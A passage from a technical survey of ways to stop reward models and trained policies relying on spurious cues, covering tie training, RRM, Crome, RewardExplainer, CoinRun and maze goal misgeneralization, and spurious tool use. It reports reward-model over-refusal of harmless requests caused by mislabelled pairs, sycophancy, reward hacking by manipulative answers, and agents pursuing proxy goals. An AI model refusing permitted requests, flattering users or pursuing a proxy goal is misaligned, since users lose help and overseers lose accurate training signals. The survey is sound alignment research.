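| Patterning, three losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Patterning, fifteen losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

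With three losses, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. Overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points and the RewardBench 2 score by 1.4. The model relied less on style, but it was no better at recognizing the correct answer when both answers had the same style. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on general-knowledge prompts but stayed at about 29% on code.

The target and the test both came from RM-Bench, so these gains may overstate how well the method works on new data. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, although Wang and colleagues also consulted it when choosing the target. They compare patterning with SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model. SteerRM raised Hard accuracy by up to 13.2 points without retraining.

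Weighting pairs by length alone did not give the same result in a single run with weights of similar size. It raised Hard accuracy to 72.0% but cut Easy accuracy to 46.3% and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. The researchers did not tune the strength of the length weights, so a milder version might do better.

### Side effects and transfer to other models

Patterning with three losses sharply reduced easy accuracy, from 96.3% to 52.2%, on the RM-Bench prompts that are harmless but sound alarming, such as asking how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these prompts is to answer, and the incorrect one is to refuse.

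Wang and colleagues looked for training pairs of the same kind and found 2,112 in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. Their average weight was only 0.27, and 27% of them had swapped labels, which rewarded the model for refusing. A comparison with other pairs of similar length suggested that length explained about 60% of the reduction in weight. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained, Easy accuracy on the harmless requests recovered to 83.0%, and the overall gain on Hard was still 14.6 points.

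The version with fifteen losses sets a separate target for each split in each of five prompt categories. It kept Easy accuracy on the harmless requests at 94.6% without manual correction, but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 chips. Developers can reuse the weights within a model family. Those from Gemma 2 9B raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2B version and 13.6 on the 27B version. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, they raised it by only 2.8 points.

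Wang and colleagues name DORM (2025) as the closest earlier method for weighting preference data. DORM sets weights for whole datasets and is meant to reduce noise rather than a chosen bias. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses estimates similar to those in patterning to decide which ties to add to the training data.

### When a longer answer is better

Length is harder to correct for than the background of a photograph. Putting a landbird in front of a lake does not change its correct label, but adding explanation to an answer may improve it. Balancing the data by length can therefore remove useful information and even create a bias toward short answers.

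Suppose half of the prompts call for detail, and on those the longer answer wins 70% of the time. On the other half, length doesn't matter and the longer answer wins 50% of the time, so it wins 60% overall. The table shows what happens if a developer weights the pairs so that longer and shorter answers win equally often overall.

| Prompts | Longer answer wins, before | Longer answer wins, after |
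|---|---|---|
| Call for detail | 70% | 61% |
| Length doesn't matter | 50% | 40% |
| All | 60% | 50% |

A model trained on the balanced data would undervalue detail where it helps and favour short answers where length should make no difference. To avoid this, the developer would have to know which prompts need detailed answers.

Some recent reward models penalize length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer and a much longer correct answer. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, chose it less often when it was long. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish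 a successful correction from an overcorrection, and shows that a length penalty can make a policy overconfident.

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured the downside of length-balancing on WebGPT. They compared three reward models: an ordinary one, one trained on length-balanced data, and their own, ALBM. ALBM scores quality and length separately, and a third component uses the prompt to set how much length counts.

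| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 0.51 |
| Length-balanced | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | −0.11 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | −0.02 |

Bu and colleagues describe the pairs in the third column as "length-sensitive", meaning that the prompts call for long answers. Balancing lowered accuracy on these pairs by 25 points. However, they sorted the pairs by which answer the judges preferred, not by what the prompt required, so accuracy would fall on these pairs even if length were purely a bias. If both kinds of pairs counted equally, balancing would raise accuracy from 58.2% to 59.2%.

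The policies' answers are some further evidence that balancing has a drawback. The policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers of 125 tokens on average, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning and 261 with the ordinary reward model. GPT-4o preferred the balanced policy's answers in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 45%, though GPT-4o may itself favor longer answers.

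ALBM's results are stronger evidence that length carries real information. Its rewards had almost no overall correlation with length, yet it was more accurate than the ordinary model. With two other base models, ALBM was slightly less accurate than ordinary training but beat length balancing by 2.3 and 5.3 points.

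## Counterfactual and tied preference pairs for reward models

As with classifiers, developers can augment a reward model's training data, using preference pairs in which the shortcut no longer predicts the winner. In some pairs, one answer is better and should win. In others, called ties, the answers are equally good but differ in a spurious attribute such as length or tone, so the reward model should score them equally.

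Three methods build counterfactual or tied preference pairs. *RRM* (short for robust reward model; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines each prompt with answers to other prompts. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, which uses a language model to improve or degrade one aspect of an answer. Crome also makes ties by placing two answers under an unrelated question. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes tie training, which in its simplest form pairs an answer with a version that differs only in style. The table gives an invented example of each kind of pair.

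| Method | Prompt | Answer A | Answer B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Why does ice float? | Ice is less dense than water. | A sonnet has 14 lines. | A wins |
| RRM | Why does ice float? | Paris is the capital of France. | A sonnet has 14 lines. | Tie |
| Crome | Why does ice float? | Ice is less dense than water. | Ice is denser than water. | A wins |
| Crome | Who wrote *Hamlet*? | Ice is less dense than water. | Ice is denser than water. | Tie |
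| Tie training | Why does ice float? | Ice is less dense than water. | Great question! Ice is less dense than water. | Tie |

### The loss for a tie

The usual loss for reward models needs a winner. For a tie, the target probability that A beats B is one half, and the cross-entropy against that target is

$$\ell_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where Δ is A's score minus B's. With equal scores, the loss is 0.693, its lowest possible value. If the scores differ by 2 in either direction, the two logarithms are −0.127 and −2.127, and the loss is 1.127.

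Crome adds this loss to the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{pairs with a winner}} \log\sigma(\Delta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} \ell_{\text{tie}}$$

The paper prints a minus sign before λ, which must be a mistake, because minimizing that version would push tied scores apart.

Tie training gets the same effect without a new loss by choosing the "winner" of each tie at random. Although the labels balance out on average, they still shrink the gap between the two responses' scores over many ties. If A's score is 2 higher than B's, labeling B the winner pushes the scores about seven times as hard as labeling A the winner, because the model already predicts that A wins.

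### RRM: answers borrowed from other prompts

Both answers in an ordinary preference pair address the prompt, so a reward model can often pick the winner by length or style, without using the prompt at all. RRM makes the prompt matter. It takes a prompt's own two answers and adds the answer pairs of two other prompts drawn at random. The six answers form 15 pairs:

- one original pair, which keeps its label;
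- eight pairs of an own answer and a borrowed one, in which the own answer wins;
- six pairs of borrowed answers, which count as ties.

Suppose that 60% of preferred answers and 40% of rejected answers contain bold text. In the eight mixed pairs, half of the winners are originally preferred answers and half are originally rejected ones, and the same is true of the losers, so 50% of each group contain bold text. Over all nine pairs with a winner, the rates are 51% for winners and 49% for losers. The mixed pairs narrow the gap in this way for any attribute that doesn't depend on the prompt, whether or not the developer has thought of it.

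The rule for mixed pairs assumes that even a rejected answer is acceptable for its own prompt. This assumption can fail in safety data. If the rejected answer gives instructions for a dangerous request, RRM still ranks it above a harmless but off-topic answer about sonnets.

Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful, so Liu and colleagues checked a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This expanded the training set from 700,000 preference pairs to 2.4 million. For ties, the filter keeps only pairs of irrelevant answers where the ordinary model scores one answer clearly higher, a likely sign that it relies on a shortcut.

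The researchers used Gemma 2 9B as a pairwise model, which reads both answers and predicts the winner instead of scoring each separately. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners, RRM raised average accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on difficult chat comparisons (Chat-Hard) rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

They then used the reward models to label answers and trained policies on the resulting pairs. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat GPT-4's, after a statistical correction for length, and its score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. ODIN is an earlier method that scores length and quality separately.

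| Reward model | Length-corrected win rate | Average length in characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 1,722 | 8.44 |

RRM's policy wrote shorter and better answers than the ordinary one. Dropping the tied pairs made almost no difference, so most of the benefit seems to come from the mixed pairs. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that pairing answers across prompts is effective.

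### Crome: changing one aspect of quality

RRM's mixed pairs teach a reward model that relevance matters, but an irrelevant answer is easy to spot. Crome creates subtler differences:

1. A language model, called the oracle, lists the attributes that determine the quality of an answer to a given question, such as accuracy or clarity.
2. It rewrites the weaker answer to improve one attribute, or the stronger answer to make one worse, changing as little else as possible. The better version wins.
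3. Crome places pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under unrelated questions and labels them as ties.
4. A reward model trained on the original data filters the new pairs, keeping those on which it is unsure or wrong.

Tied pairs correct a side effect of the rewriting. A clearer answer is often longer, so a pair meant to teach the reward model to prefer clearer answers can also teach it to prefer longer ones. When the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question, neither clarity nor length makes one better, so labeling them a tie trains the model not to reward length in itself.

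Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealized setting, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that each edit changes one core attribute and that core attributes do not affect spurious ones. An edit that makes a response both clearer and longer violates the second assumption, so the proof doesn't cover the case that tied pairs are meant to address.

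The researchers trained plain, RRM and Crome models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the oracle. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench. "Separate" models score each answer on its own, as in the Bradley-Terry setup.

| Base model | Type | Plain, average | RRM, average | Crome, average | RRM, Chat-Hard | Crome, Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
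| Gemma 2 9B | Pairwise | 81.22% | 82.54% | 87.84% | 71.05% | 72.30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Separate | 79.14% | 83.46% | 85.46% | 69.15% | 65.83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Pairwise | 78.18% | 82.04% | 83.15% | 64.80% | 61.73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Separate | 72.73% | 78.20% | 80.81% | 59.65% | 58.66% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Pairwise | 53.75% | 66.23% | 70.69% | 43.75% | 50.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Separate | 65.52% | 66.95% | 72.45% | 49.34% | 53.62% |

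Crome has the highest average in all six rows but scores lower than RRM on Chat-Hard in three of them. With the pairwise Gemma 2 9B model, most of its lead over RRM comes from safety (87.1% vs. 74.7%) and reasoning (94.4% vs. 87.3%).

Some of that lead may come from knowledge about safety and reasoning encoded in the oracle, not just from reduced reliance on shortcuts. When the researchers replaced Gemini with the smaller Gemma 3 27B, Crome's lead over RRM on the same model shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6, and Crome trailed RRM by 3.3 points on Chat-Hard.

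reWordBench tests for shortcuts more directly by changing the wording or format of RewardBench examples without changing their meaning. Crome's pairwise Gemma 2 9B model beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. However, both models lost a similar share of their RewardBench accuracy (19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM), so Crome's advantage on reworded text is mostly the advantage it already had on the original text.

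### Which kind of tie works best

Srivastava and colleagues also compared several kinds of tie, always together with the rewritten pairs:

- **Unrelated question:** two answers under a question that neither addresses, as in standard Crome.
- **Paraphrase:** an answer and a reworded version of it.
- **Matched content:** the preferred answer and a version of the rejected answer, rewritten to match the preferred one's content but keep its own style.

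All of the variants with ties did better than the one without. Unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, including its Chat-Hard subset, while matched content did best on reWordBench.

This split may come from a weakness in each design. A language model that paraphrases an answer or matches its content can accidentally change its quality, so some of these ties have the wrong label. Ties that place answers under unrelated questions avoid this problem because they need no rewriting, but they contain only off-topic answers. A reward model could learn to ignore style in off-topic answers and still reward it in relevant ones, which ties between relevant answers prevent.

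The study's further tests of Crome used best-of-*N* selection, in which an unchanged language model writes *N* answers and the reward model picks one. With *N* = 32, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 45% of comparisons and RRM's in 22%, and called the rest ties. Crome's picks also complied with fewer harmful requests. The study did not use Crome's scores to train a policy. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because it changes the policy to produce whatever answers score highest, including kinds the original model would almost never write.

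### Why preference training learns spurious attributes

Liu and colleagues trained their policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reinforcement learning. DPO trains a policy π directly on preference pairs, starting from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

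where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. This is the reward model's loss with β times the log-ratio in place of the score, so the policy acts as its own reward model and can learn the same shortcuts.

Moya and colleagues analyze a policy that gives each feature of an answer a fixed weight. Take one core feature, such as correctness, and one spurious feature, such as length. For each pair, let $d_c$ and $d_s$ be the preferred answer's lead on the two features. If training changes the policy only slightly, their result gives the spurious feature a weight of

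$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[d_s] - \mathbb{E}[d_c d_s]\,\mathbb{E}[d_c]}{\mathbb{E}[d_c^2]\,\mathbb{E}[d_s^2] - \mathbb{E}[d_c d_s]^2}$$

The numerator contains two sources of reliance on the spurious feature. The first is an average difference in that feature between preferred and rejected answers, such as preferred answers being longer. The second is a correlation between the spurious and core features, which can shift weight from the core feature to the spurious one.

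Suppose that β and both average squares are 1, the average core lead is 0.4, the average spurious lead is 0.3, and $\mathbb{E}[d_c d_s]$ is 0.5. The core feature then gets a weight of 0.67 and the spurious feature 0.27. If the average spurious lead were zero, the spurious weight would be −0.53, so the policy would penalize a feature unrelated to quality.

The formula depends only on averages over the training distribution, so more pairs from the same source make the estimates of those averages more precise but don't change the value where the weight settles. Moya and colleagues confirmed this by testing a small neural network on data with the spurious correlation reversed. The network's accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, according to an accompanying post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*.

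The two sources can also cancel, as they do in the example if the average spurious lead is 0.2. More generally, they cancel if the spurious feature predicts the preference only through the core feature and the model measures the core feature perfectly. This agrees with the toy model of Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues. Real models measure quality imperfectly, and judges sometimes respond to style itself, so exact cancellation is unlikely.

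### What ties change

In a tie, the answers have equal core features, so $d_c$ is zero, and random labels make the average of $d_s$ zero. Ties therefore change only one quantity in the formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[d_s^2] \;\rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[d_s^2] + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,t$$

Here α is the share of training pairs that have a real winner, and *t* is the average squared spurious difference in the ties. Ties increase the denominator, which reduces the spurious weight. In the example above, with *t* = 5, the spurious weight falls from 0.27 to 0.15 when 10% of the pairs are ties, and to 0.08 when 25% are. The core weight rises from 0.67 to 0.76 because the core feature now accounts for more of the preferences.

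Moya and colleagues tested tie training on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model that had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. In the training data, irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size correlated almost perfectly with quality. High-contrast ties were pairs of nearly equal hotels that differed greatly in these details.

| Training | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
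|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| High-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

With high-contrast ties, the model did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent. A small remaining weight on the spurious details would explain this. Reversed details always count against the better hotel, but a small weight rarely overcomes that hotel's real advantages. Random details can tip any close comparison. The post gives the share of ties as 30%, but the paper gives α = 0.3, which would mean 70% by the paper's definition.

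The post leaves verbosity, sycophancy and larger models to future work. It also discusses who decides that two answers are equally good, since the ties will contain errors if some attribute can fool even a careful judge. In a reply to a reader, the author agrees that training on ties cannot improve on the best available judgement, but says it can reduce reliance on attributes that fool only a hasty judge.

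### Choosing which ties to train on

High-contrast ties worked better than low-contrast ones, so a developer with a limited budget should select ties carefully. *Selective Tie Learning* proposes two ways to select them, both starting from a model trained without ties.

The first uses influence functions to estimate each tie's effect on spurious reliance. Reliance is the average squared contribution of the spurious features to the score gap between two answers. If a tie has a score gap of *m*, its estimated benefit is proportional to

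$$\tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) a$$

where *a* measures how well the tie's spurious difference lines up with the model's current reliance, after allowing for how the rest of the training data resists the change. A tie with a gap of zero has no effect, because the model already treats the answers as equal. A tie can also do harm if *a* and *m* have opposite signs.

Picking the ties with the highest influence is provably the best choice when the added weight is small, but computing influence requires the gradient of every tie and an approximate inverse Hessian.

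The second method picks the ties with the largest score gaps, which requires only running the model on each answer. If the spurious differences follow a suitable normal distribution, the expected benefit of a tie with gap $m$ is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, so a gap of 2 gives about 76 times the benefit of a gap of 0.2. RRM's filter similarly discards ties for which the ordinary reward model's predicted preference is close to even.

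The paper tested both methods on Llama 3.2 1B with reversed correlations. One task was choosing hotels. In the other, the safer of two answers was always preferred and usually contained more emojis. Each tie in that task paired a safe answer with the same answer without emojis. The table compares the score-gap method with random selection, using 500 ties.

| Task | Random ties | Largest score gaps |
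|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 tied pairs with large score gaps did better than 750 random ones, and on emojis, 500 were enough. Selecting pairs by influence instead of score gap took more computation but gave similar results on hotels and slightly worse results on emojis.

These tests used pairs constructed to be almost exact ties. With real answers, a large gap may reflect a true difference in quality. Picking the largest gaps would then favour pairs wrongly labelled as ties, much as JTT favours mislabelled images.

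### Pairs aimed at length and sycophancy

A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can build preference pairs that target it. For length, a language model can pad an answer without adding information, and the two versions form a tie. For example, if a user says that a model scored 68% before an update and should now score about 70%, and asks what to expect, "About 70%" ties with a version that says the same thing twice. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, a tie can consist of two answers that are identical except that one praises the question. If one answer agrees with the user by making a false claim, that answer is worse, and the correct one should be preferred.

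A second design puts the suspected attribute into the losing answer, so that the better answer wins despite lacking it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use this design but first search for the attributes automatically:

1. A language model, the explainer, compares two answers and proposes behaviours that might have earned one of them a higher reward.
2. Another language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it.
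3. DPO trains the explainer to prefer explanations that pass.
4. The trained explainer examines many pairs, and a language model groups the results and picks out behaviours that seem unrelated to quality.
5. GPT-4o writes these behaviours into rejected answers, and the reward model trains on the new pairs.

On one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's explanations passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. The method found six suspected biases from 50 answer pairs scored by another model, RM-Mistral-7B. They include padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, and overly firm wording.

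He and colleagues tested the retrained models on RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 matched pairs of good and manipulative answers from *HARVE* (2026). JudgeBench measures general ability. As a control, they trained each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. Each cell gives accuracy before retraining, after the control, and after training on the targeted pairs.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | Sycophancy pairs only | JudgeBench |
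|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8% | 68.6 / 66.2 / 72.4% | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7% | 77.6 / 72.4 / 78.6% | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0% | 79.5 / 76.2 / 77.1% | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3% |

Ordinary data account for at least 60% of the gain on RewardHackBench, and the targeted pairs add another 0.4 to 3.1 points. The targeted pairs help most clearly on sycophancy, where ordinary data made all three models worse. They fully reversed that decline in two models and partly reversed it in Skywork.

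Other methods change the reward model instead of the data. *HARVE* removes directions associated with manipulation from the model's last layer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the model's internal representation so that attributes such as length cannot affect the reward.

Putting the attribute only into losing answers can train a reward model to penalize it, a risk that ties avoid. The tie loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so it stops changing the model once the attribute no longer affects the score. With the losing-answer design, the loss keeps falling as the model penalizes the attribute more. For example, one of RewardExplainer's six suspected biases is a preference for answers that state how uncertain they are. A reward model trained with such statements only in losing answers could learn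 to penalize them even when they are accurate and useful.

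## Training policies on situations where the proxy fails

In reinforcement learning, minority groups correspond to distinguishing situations, where a proxy goal earns less reward than the intended one. A developer upweights these situations by making them occur more often during training.

Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, and a program puts the cheese in the top-left corner of 999 mazes out of 1,000. "Go to the corner" is then a proxy for "go to the cheese". If the program generates mazes with the cheese elsewhere 100 times as often, their share rises from 0.1% to about 9%. RWG repeats the same 56 waterbirds on land, but a maze generator can produce a new exception each time, which makes the exceptions harder to memorize.

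### When a proxy-pursuing policy counts as near-optimal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call each maze, or other version of a task, a level. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the average return of policy π in level θ under the intended goal *R*, and $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ its return under the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

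$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

In a *C*-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy achieves a return under the intended goal that is more than *C* below the best possible.

A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the cheese is also the shortest path to the corner. A maze in which walls block every path to the cheese is also non-distinguishing, because no policy can get any reward there.

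Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that every level is either *C*-distinguishing or non-distinguishing, with *C*-distinguishing levels making up a share α of training and a larger share β of later use. Training rarely finds the best policy, so a policy counts as near-optimal if its average training return is within ε of the best. By Theorem 1 of the paper, if α ≤ ε, some near-optimal policy is optimal for the proxy in later use and falls more than β*C* short of the best return under the intended goal.

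The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In later use it loses more than *C* in a share β of the levels.

For example, let ε = 0.02 and *C* = 0.5. Suppose the best policy earns 0.9 in every level, while the proxy policy earns 0.9 in non-distinguishing levels and 0.1 in distinguishing ones.

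| | Training | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinguishing levels | 1% | 90% |
| Average return, best policy | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Average return, proxy policy | 0.892 | 0.180 |
| Shortfall | 0.008 | 0.720 |

The proxy policy is well within the tolerance in training but loses 0.72 in later use, more than the guaranteed minimum of β*C* = 0.45. If 5% of the training levels were distinguishing, its training shortfall would be 0.04, and it would no longer count as near-optimal. A policy that pursued the proxy in only half of those distinguishing levels would still count as near-optimal.

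The theorem shows that such a policy exists but does not guarantee that training will find it. Which near-optimal policy an agent learns depends partly on what its network learns most easily, so the share of distinguishing levels it needs must be determined by experiment.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in a random place, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

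The researchers then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. When just 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, agents ran past the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced these failures further. Because an agent can hit a coin by accident, the researchers calculated how often a policy would miss the coin if it were invisible. Even agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed the visible coin less often than that, so they may not have ignored it completely.

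The exceptions don't always have to cover every position. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to reach coins anywhere in the level. But in maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around one corner, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

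It can also be unclear which proxy an agent has learned. A CoinRun agent that runs to the end of a level may have learned to move right or to reach the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned to move right. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Placing the coin at random works against both proxies, but a narrower change to the levels might miss one.

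### How many distinguishing levels are enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested smaller shares of distinguishing levels, from 0.001% to 10%, in three kinds of maze. Ordinary training drew new levels from the same mix throughout. The last column gives the approximate share at which ordinary training stopped producing goal misgeneralization.

| Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
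|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach a dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on the usual levels. On distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use, so they failed because they pursued the wrong goal, not because they lacked skill.

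The share needed also depends on how prominent the proxy is. In the dish mazes, the agent's input had one layer showing the cheese's position and six identical layers showing the dish's position. With only one dish layer, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Adding dish layers made ordinary training much more likely to fail.

When 0.1% of levels in the dish mazes were distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped pursuing the proxy if training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since longer training should lower ε. When distinguishing levels were even rarer, 1.5 billion steps were not enough to stop agents from pursuing the proxy.

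A developer who cannot recognize distinguishing levels can search for them automatically by looking for high regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best achievable return. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents more often on high-regret levels, a 1% share of distinguishing levels was enough in the corner mazes.

The order of training may matter too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, then retrained most of them to reach a different one. In tests with pairs of objects, the agents still valued features of their first target. If the two targets shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agents valued the second target's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

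In these experiments, the second-stage mazes contained only the new target, so an agent never lost reward by preferring the old one. More training on the intended goal alone may therefore leave the old preference in place, so a developer who discovers a proxy late in training should probably add situations where the proxy fails.

It is hard to predict which feature will become the proxy. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

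### Spurious tool use by language models

A language-model agent can learn a shortcut for choosing a tool. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 maths problems, for which code helps. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, whichever tools it used.

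The researchers added a cue to the factual questions only. One cue was an instruction to put the final answer between special tags, which is irrelevant to whether a search is needed. They then gave the model maths problems with and without the cue and compared how often it searched. In further runs, they weakened the correlation by also adding the cue to some maths problems. The table shows the results for the tag instruction. The last column is for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the model had not trained on.

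| Share of cued training examples that were factual | Search rate with cue | Search rate without cue | Difference in points | Difference on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.4% | 1.7% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 13.4% | 1.3% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 13.5% | 1.8% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut was still strong when 20% of the cued examples were maths problems, but it almost disappeared at 30%. Each row comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

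The exceptions may have had so little effect at 80% partly because an unnecessary search often doesn't make the answer wrong. The strongest cue, a source label resembling an entry in a web index, raised the search rate on GSM8K from 0.9% to 40.1%, but accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. A reward for correct answers therefore did little to discourage unnecessary searches. Other cues reduced accuracy more. For example, accuracy on GSM8K was 81.6% with the tag instruction and 93.4% without it.

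The reverse setup, with cues that suggested code on the maths problems, did not make the model use Python unnecessarily. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on maths. The researchers suggest that a cue becomes linked to a tool only if the model is learning to use that tool successfully. The cue's meaning also mattered. When the researchers put the code cues on factual questions, the search rate on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points.

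As a remedy, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary, meaning that a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool. The total reward became

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5\,k$$

where *k* is the number of unnecessary calls. A correct answer with one unnecessary search then earns 0.5 instead of 1. With this reward, none of the three search cues raised the search rate on maths problems by more than 0.3 points, and accuracy on those problems held up.

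This may overstate how well the remedy works. Only factual questions carried the cue in these training runs, so the penalty could break the link between cue and search only on factual questions where the judge marked a search as unnecessary. The model may simply have learned to search less. The paper reports the remedy's results for maths problems but not for factual questions, where a model that had stopped searching would do badly.

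### Training a model to answer alike with and without a cue

A cue can also change a model's answer, as when a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, proposed a way to correct this with pairs of prompts:

1. Ask the model a question without a misleading cue and save its response.
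2. Add a cue to the question, such as a user's remark that a certain option seems right.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the altered question.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{x} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where *y* is the saved response and the sum runs over the altered versions of the question. If the cue lowers the probability of the saved response to 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At a probability of 0.9, it is only 0.11. This is supervised fine-tuning and not reinforcement learning, but the altered questions do the job of distinguishing situations, because following the cue leads to a higher loss.

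The method needs no correct answers, since the model supplies its own targets. Chua and colleagues chose the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes correct. If it were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests.

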